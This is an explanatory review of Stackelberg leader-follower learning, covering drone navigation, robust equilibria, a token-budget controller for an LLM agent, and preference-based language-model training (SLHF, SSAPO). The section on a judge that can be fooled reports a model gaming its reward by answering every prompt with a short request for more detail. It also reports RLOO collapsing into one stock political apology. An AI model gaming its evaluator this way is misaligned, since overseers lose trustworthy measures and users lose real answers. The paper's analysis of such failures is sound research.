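The leader's reward is the share of true targets reached, minus penalties for wrong targets, collisions and wasted movement. The follower's reward depends on progress towards its current target and distance from obstacles. Because the follower has limited ability, it does better if it trains on the kinds of flights its leader orders, and the leader does better if it orders flights that this follower can complete. A perfect follower would fly well to any target, so its best response would be the same for every leader.

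The two therefore take turns learning. While the follower stays fixed, the leader runs a set of searches. After each one, a vision-language model reviews the record and writes a guideline, which the system stores with a running estimate of the reward earned when the leader uses it. For each new search, the leader gets guidelines that fit the description and have worked well before. The follower then trains on the routes the leader ordered. A small expert network with an exact map of the obstacles flies them, and the follower learns to imitate it from camera images.

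The follower's motion consists of two displacements and a turn, all continuous. The model divides the range of each into 256 intervals and chooses an interval for one at a time, so it makes three choices among 256 options instead of one among 16.8 million combinations. A displacement is at most 6 metres in either direction, so each interval covers 5 centimetres or less. This fine division is practical because the follower imitates an expert and does not need to compare the returns of all the combinations.

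The table gives the share of targets that the system came within 20 metres of. The figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for four leader models and three starting distances.

| Stage | Targets reached |
|---|---|
| Before either learns | 18.5% |
| After the leader's first update | 21.7% |
| After the follower's first update | 25.4% |
| After the leader's second update | 21.1% |
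| After the follower's second update | 29.1% |

Performance dropped after the leader's second update because the leader had begun ordering flights unlike those the follower had trained on, and it recovered once the follower caught up. The last two stages use the same leader, so the 8-point gain between them comes from the follower. Some of that gain may come from more training, since the follower also made another pass over a larger set of flights. Giving a follower the same amount of extra training on random flights would separate the effect of more training from the effect of training on the leader's flights.

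In one scene, at a starting distance of 300 metres, the best of four versions of *CoNav-UAV*, each with a different leader model, reached 37.2% of targets, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier method. The test in that scene had only 31 instructions. In two other scenes, the best version led the strongest competitor by about 4 to 13 percentage points, except at one distance, where it was slightly behind.

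Its supplement notes that this kind of alternation can converge only to a pair of policies that are each best against the other, which, as in the duopoly, is generally not a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader could give up on targets that the follower could learn to reach. Suppose target A is worth 1 and target B 0.5, but the follower currently crashes on the way to A. The leader learns to order B, the follower gets more practice at B, and A stays out of reach. A leader that anticipated the retraining would order A. The follower keeps its original training flights, which cover many routes, so this risk is reduced but not eliminated.

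Gerstgrasser and Parkes found a similar problem in the restaurant game. When the follower kept its Q-table between leader updates instead of resetting it, both players could settle on the follower's favourite restaurant.

Most of the remaining failures in *CoNav-UAV* start when the leader chooses the wrong target. At most 18.3% of the targets that the best leader model sent the follower to were correct, while the follower completed 87.6% of its flights in a separate test with known destinations. All results come from simulation.

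### Small errors that cost the leader a lot

A trained follower is rarely exactly optimal, and its small errors can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In this game, the leader picks a row, the follower sees it and picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 1.00 | 0, 0.99 |
| **B** | 60, 1.00 | 55, 0.50 |

If the follower always gives its best reply, the leader should pick A and get 100. But a follower that overestimates its payoff from Right by 0.02 replies to A with Right, so it loses 0.01 and the leader loses 100. B is much safer, because the follower would lose 0.50 by replying with Right, and the leader would still get 55.

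*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that plans for the worst reply among those that reduce the follower's payoff by less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, A is worth 0 to this leader and B is worth 60. If the follower sees only the probabilities, the leader can do much better by committing to a mixture. When the leader plays A with probability $p$, choosing Right reduces the follower's expected payoff by $0.5 - 0.49p$. This loss is at least 0.05 when $p$ is at most 0.918, so the leader no longer has to plan for Right. At $p = 0.918$ the leader gets $60 + 40p = 96.7$, so protection against the follower's errors lowers its payoff by only 3.3.

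Gan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the payoffs, this loss shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta$ once $\delta$ is small. But the robust commitment is harder to find than the ordinary one, because even approximating it to high accuracy is NP-hard.

Assuming a favourable reply is even riskier when there are several followers. A single indifferent follower loses nothing by helping the leader, but the equilibrium that suits the leader best may be bad for a group of followers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) therefore has the leader plan for the worst approximate equilibrium among its followers in a continuous-time game.

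### Regret for each player

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* measures each player's error with a separate regret. Follower regret is how much more the follower could earn against the leader's current policy. Leader regret is how much more the leader could earn by changing its policy, assuming the follower best-responds both before and after the change.

In the game above, suppose the leader picks A and the follower mistakenly replies with Right. The follower's regret is only 0.01, and the leader's regret is zero because A is the best choice against a follower that best-responds. Yet the leader gets 0 instead of 100. A designer therefore has to measure the leader's payoff against the actual follower, as well as the two regrets.

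Follower regret is easier to check than leader regret, because estimating leader regret requires finding the follower's new best response to every alternative leader policy. To check follower regret, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze each trained leader and trained the follower for 50 more rounds. The follower did not improve, except in experiments they had designed to fail. Such a check could still miss an error worth only 0.01 to the follower.

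The resource-aware framework applies these ideas to a language-model agent that works over several turns. The leader is a controller that sets a quality target and a subsidy $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The follower decides how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the prompt should be and how much to use tools. Its utility counts only a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the tokens it uses, so at $\alpha = 0.4$ a 1,000-token response counts as 600 tokens. It also loses utility if quality falls below the target.

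The follower learns by imitating choices that heuristic rules labelled as good, and the leader then trains against it. Since these labels are not best responses, the follower's regret could be large. The paper does not estimate either player's regret, but it proves that if a player's value in a simulator differs from its real value by at most $\delta$, that player's regret in the real system is at most $2\delta$ higher than in the simulator. The factor of two arises because the simulated value may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for a better one. The leader's value here is what it would get against a best-responding follower.

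This simulator's quality scores had a correlation of only 0.028 with those from real model calls, and the learned controllers often chose extreme settings. The final version therefore forces each setting into a range that had worked in tests, such as 0.35 to 0.65 for prompt detail.

The main experiment compared five strategies on 60 turns each, with another language model scoring quality.

| Strategy | Tokens per turn | Quality |
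|---|---|---|
| Middle baseline | 933.7 | 0.888 |
| Conservative baseline | 703.8 | 0.899 |
| Learned, limited settings | 581.1 | 0.894 |
| Learned with task types, limited settings | 817.2 | 0.904 |
| Learned with task types, no limits | 263.5 | 0.824 |

The first learned controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than the conservative baseline ($p = 0.022$). The difference in quality was not significant ($p = 0.44$), but the author rightly warns that this does not show equal quality. If the author picked this controller from the three learned ones after seeing the results, the evidence for the reduction in tokens is weaker than the $p$-value suggests.

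It is unclear how much of the saving comes from leader-follower learning. Prompt detail had by far the largest effect on token use in the paper's tests, and the limits lowered this controller's average prompt-detail setting from 0.80 to 0.60. Testing the same controller without the limits, and a fixed setting within the limits, would show what the leader's decisions add.

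## Leader-follower training of language models from preferences

A language model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its actions are discrete, so CSQ's search through all pairs would work in principle, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to list. The leader also can't use the slope of the follower's reply, as it does in CS-MADDPG, because one token can't be changed gradually into another. But a language model can give the probability of any answer it writes, and the methods below train it by changing those probabilities.

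In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers they prefer, a reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and developers train the language model to score highly. A single score per answer cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Some newer methods therefore use a preference model $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which gives the probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is preferred to answer $y'$.

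### A writer and a reviser

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, turn these comparisons into a game. The leader, with policy $\pi$, writes an answer $y$. The follower, with policy $\omega$, sees the prompt and that answer and writes $y'$, which it wants the preference model to prefer. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega}\big[p(y' \succ y \mid x)\big] - \tau_F\, \mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, \omega^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

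The last term penalizes the follower for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average, over the follower's own replies, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the follower divided by its probability under the reference.

The leader wants an answer that still does well after the reply. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[V(x,y)\big] - \tau_L\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad V(x,y) = \min_{\omega}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] + \tau_F\, \mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, \omega^{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

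For any answer, the follower's objective is 1 minus the expression in braces, so whatever one player gains there the other loses.

The follower's penalty gives it a unique best reply. The preference term is linear in the follower's probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one maximum. At that maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, which means that $p(y' \succ y \mid x) - \tau_F \log(\omega/\omega^{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every reply. Solving for $\omega$ gives

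$$\omega^*(y' \mid x,y) = \frac{\omega^{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x,y)\, \exp\big(p(y' \succ y \mid x)/\tau_F\big)}{Z(x,y)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference treats all replies alike, the penalty is the entropy bonus of the linear-quadratic games apart from a constant.

### Two answers and a near-tie

Suppose only two answers exist, A and B, and the leader writes A. The follower can repeat A, which wins half the time, or write B, which wins with probability $q$. Without a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, the follower repeats A when $q$ is below 0.5 and writes B when $q$ is above 0.5. With the penalty, and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, it writes B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(q-0.5)/\tau_F})$.

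| Chance that B is preferred to A | B without penalty | B at $\tau_F = 0.1$ | B at $\tau_F = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | never | 27% | almost never |
| 0.49 | never | 48% | under 0.01% |
| 0.51 | always | 52% | over 99.99% |
| 0.60 | always | 73% | almost always |

At $\tau_F = 0.1$ the reply changes smoothly through the tie. Pásztor and colleagues got their best results with both penalty weights at 0.001, where the formula still gives a continuous reply but one that nearly jumps at the tie.

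That matters less here than in the matrix game, where the leader's payoff fell sharply at the point where the follower was indifferent. Even without a penalty, a leader that writes A wins 50% of comparisons at $q = 0.49$ and 49% at $q = 0.51$. Because the game is zero-sum, when two responses give the follower nearly the same payoff, they also give the leader nearly the same payoff. The penalty mainly makes the solution unique and keeps the text close to what the reference model would write.

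The leader's best policy also has a closed form, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(V(x,y)/\tau_L)$ and rescales the results. The proof by Pásztor and colleagues leaves the follower's penalty out of $V$, so its formula solves a slightly different problem. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, keep the penalty in a more general version of the game, which gives $V = 1 - \tau_F \log Z$. At $q = 0.6$ and $\tau_F = 0.1$, a leader that writes A wins 42.7% of comparisons, but the penalty raises $V$ to 0.438. It adds the same 0.011 for B, so it doesn't affect the choice in this example, but with more answers the amount can vary between them. Uniqueness holds whether or not $V$ includes the penalty.

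Neither formula can produce an answer directly, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply.

### What the leader gives up by being seen

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Without penalties, the leader writes A, the follower replies with C, and the leader wins 40% of comparisons. The leader would win only 30% by writing B or C.

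If both players write at the same time, each should choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and each wins half the time. Letting the follower see its answer puts the leader at a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, and lowers its win rate by ten points. But the leader can settle on one answer, whereas players in the Nash solution must randomise.

Pásztor and colleagues focus more on how the follower can be used after training. A model usually learns from many people's preferences but then serves one user, who can ask for another answer. If the three groups are equally large, two independent draws from the Nash solution include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. A leader's answer followed by the follower's reply includes it 67% of the time. If the follower then replies to its own reply, the third answer completes the cycle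 and raises this to 100%.

### Two speeds, one network

The idealised algorithm, StackelbergGDA, stores a probability for every answer and every reply. At each step the leader moves up the gradient of the shared objective and the follower moves down it, with a learning rate $\kappa$ times the leader's. The algorithm then adjusts both sets of probabilities so that they are non-negative and add up to 1.

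The leader uses its ordinary gradient. It doesn't need a term for how the follower's policy will change, because the follower's best reply to an answer depends only on that answer and not on how often the leader writes it. The leader still learns to anticipate replies because the algorithm scores each answer after the follower has replied to it.

For real text, Pásztor and colleagues estimate the gradients from samples. In each batch, the leader answers some prompts, the follower replies, and the preference model scores the pairs. Training then makes the leader's successful answers and the follower's successful replies more likely, without differentiating through the words themselves.

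A single network serves as both leader and follower to save memory. As the follower, it receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. Both roles now share one learning rate, and $\kappa$ becomes the weight of the follower's part of the loss. The printed loss has two errors. The follower's penalty has the wrong sign, which would reward the follower for moving away from the reference model, and the KL divergence term uses a ratio of probabilities instead of the logarithm of that ratio. Both errors may be absent from the experiments.

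The proofs cover the idealised problem. Exactly one equilibrium exists when both penalties are positive and the reference models give every answer some probability. Standard results also show that the average of the policies over all training steps converges to this equilibrium, but they don't show that the final policies do. Formenti and colleagues state a theorem that the final policies converge under a different update, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but this result also assumes a stored probability for every answer.

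These results do not extend to the network, because the convergence argument needs an objective that is concave in the leader's probabilities and convex in the follower's, and the objective may not have these properties in the network's weights. Sharing the network between the leader and the follower adds another difficulty, because every update to the follower also changes the leader.

### Preference rates

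The main experiment starts from the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two baselines are the RLHF algorithm RLOO and Nash-MD-PG, which approximates the Nash solution. The judge combines five reward models trained on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and counts simpler and shorter answers as better. An answer's preference rate is the share of the five models that favour it. Pásztor and colleagues collected 20 answers to each test prompt and found that the judge's preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts.

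Each cell below gives how often the judge preferred the row's answers to the column's.

| | Original model | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The leader ties with Nash-MD-PG, and the follower beats both. But the follower has a draft to work from, so a fairer test gives every model a draft to improve. The next table shows how often the judge preferred the revision to the draft.

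| Model that revises | Draft by original model | Draft by RLOO | Draft by Nash-MD-PG | Draft by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9% | 44.3% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 70.8% | 60.0% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Follower | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 60.6% |

It clearly helps to train a model to revise, and the skill carries over to drafts by models it never trained with. However, the follower improves the leader's drafts about as often as it improves Nash-MD-PG's, so there is no sign that the leader learned to write drafts that are harder to improve. A reviser trained on drafts from a fixed model might do just as well. Comparing it with the follower would show whether the leader's part of the game contributes anything.

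The advantage over Nash-MD-PG also shrinks as the models get larger. With 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the leader wins 38% and 36% of comparisons against Nash-MD-PG. The follower wins 51% and 49%, so its revised answers are roughly as good as Nash-MD-PG's first attempts.

Asking for more than one revision helped little. Pásztor and colleagues sampled up to five answers from each model, kept the best according to one of the five reward models, and compared it with the best of the same number of answers from the original model. The leader-follower model's win rate rose from 73.8% with one answer to 77.3% with two, then fell to 76.5% with five. Nash-MD-PG stayed near 72%. RLOO fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because it had collapsed into giving the same apology for not discussing politics, so it is also a weak baseline.

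### A judge that can be fooled

The judge that scored these tests had also been used to train the models. On held-out comparisons, its reward models picked the answer people had rated higher 78% of the time for verbosity, but only 59% to 61% for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, where guessing would get 50%. At 1.5 billion parameters and $\kappa = 1$, the leader reached a preference rate of 85% over the original model by answering every prompt with a short request for more detail.

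Formenti and colleagues use a leader-follower game to look for such weaknesses. They train several preference models and measure how much these disagree about a pair of answers. The leader writes an answer that keeps disagreement low, and the follower writes one that raises it. People could then label the resulting pairs. In small experiments with a synthetic source of true preferences, the trained models found more pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict than the reference models.

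A larger test of Stackelberg learning is less exposed to this problem because the judge used in training did not score the results. Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter judge. They then evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify.

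| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Same start, trained with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. Here it used answers and feedback from frontier models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The follower's large lead over DPO depends on the length adjustment, and its revisions score ten points lower than the leader's answers on instruction-following. The starting model's accuracy also fell when it was asked to revise, from 67.5% to 59.9%, so the drop did not originate in the training.

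### A follower that disturbs the data

The follower does not have to generate text. In STA-RLHF, described in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the follower is an adversary that changes the preference data so that the leader learns to tolerate wrong labels.

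For each comparison, let the margin $\xi$ measure how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, both relative to a reference model. DPO maximises the average of $\log\sigma(\xi)$, where $\sigma(\xi) = 1/(1+e^{-\xi})$, so it favours large positive margins. Write $\hat\alpha_\pi$ for the distribution of margins under policy $\pi$. The follower may replace it with any distribution $\alpha$ reachable by moving the margins an average distance of at most $\epsilon$, known as the Wasserstein distance $W_1$:

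$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\alpha:\, W_1(\alpha, \hat\alpha_\pi) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \alpha}\big[\log \sigma(\xi)\big].$$

An equilibrium consists of a policy that solves this problem and a worst-case distribution for that policy. Chu and colleagues claim that one exists if the set of policies is closed and bounded and margins vary continuously with the policy. The margins must also be bounded, because otherwise the follower can always raise the loss a little more by moving fewer comparisons further. For example, if every margin starts at 0, the average loss starts at 0.693. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the follower can raise it to 0.786 by moving 1% of the comparisons down by 10, or to 0.792 by moving 0.1% down by 100. The loss approaches 0.793 but never reaches it, so no worst-case distribution exists.

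The paper's Lemma 3.1 shows that, with unbounded margins, the follower lowers the leader's objective by exactly $\epsilon$ in the limit for every policy. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, so the leader should still choose the DPO policy. The robustness the paper claims must therefore come from limiting the margins to a fixed range, as the practical algorithm does. The paper also bounds the policy's regret by $2\epsilon$, but it defines performance by the margin distribution alone, so every policy has zero regret.

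In the convergence theorem, the leader and follower take turns, with a penalty on large changes to the leader's policy. According to the theorem, their error near an equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round if the leader's penalised objective is strongly concave and the margins change gradually with the policy. The argument in the proof is that because the follower's payoff changes gradually, its choice does too. This doesn't follow, since two very different choices can have almost the same payoff.

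### Results from 2,000 labelled comparisons

The practical algorithm, SSAPO, starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled comparisons, a thirtieth of the UltraFeedback dataset. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, although Chu and colleagues call these labels human. In each of three further rounds, the model answers new prompts and ranks its own answers, the follower perturbs the rankings, and the model trains on the result. The closest baseline, SPA, also labels its own data but has no follower.

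| Model and method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on 2,000 labels | 9.0% | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.4% | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.4% | 6.68 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, DPO on 2,000 labels | 20.6% | – |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SPA | 21.9% | 7.86 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.3% | 8.03 |

On AlpacaEval, Mistral trained with SSAPO also beat Zephyr, a Mistral-based model that was trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels and scored 11.8%. On MT-Bench, which tests skills such as mathematics and coding, Mistral did slightly worse with SSAPO than with the other methods.

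Most of the gain on AlpacaEval comes from self-labelling. Mistral scored 19.8% with $\epsilon = 0$, which removes the follower, and 23.2% with $\epsilon = 0.05$. This 3.4-point difference may not be reliable, because a change that should only have helped lowered the score by more. SSAPO approximates the loss with straight lines, and using seven lines instead of six, which should make the approximation more accurate, lowered the score from 23.2% to 19.1%. Chu and colleagues suspect that the solver became unstable.

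It is also unclear how the follower affects the leader in the program. The printed algorithm weights each comparison by a sum that the follower's constraints fix at 1, so every comparison counts equally, as in DPO. The follower's choice could affect the leader only through an optional penalty that pulls the margins towards their disturbed values.

Flipping a quarter of the 2,000 initial labels tests robustness to noise more directly. Mistral's score fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while LLaMA's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels kept LLaMA from overfitting. Repeated runs would show whether LLaMA's gain is real, and running SPA on the same corrupted labels would show whether the follower protects against the noise.
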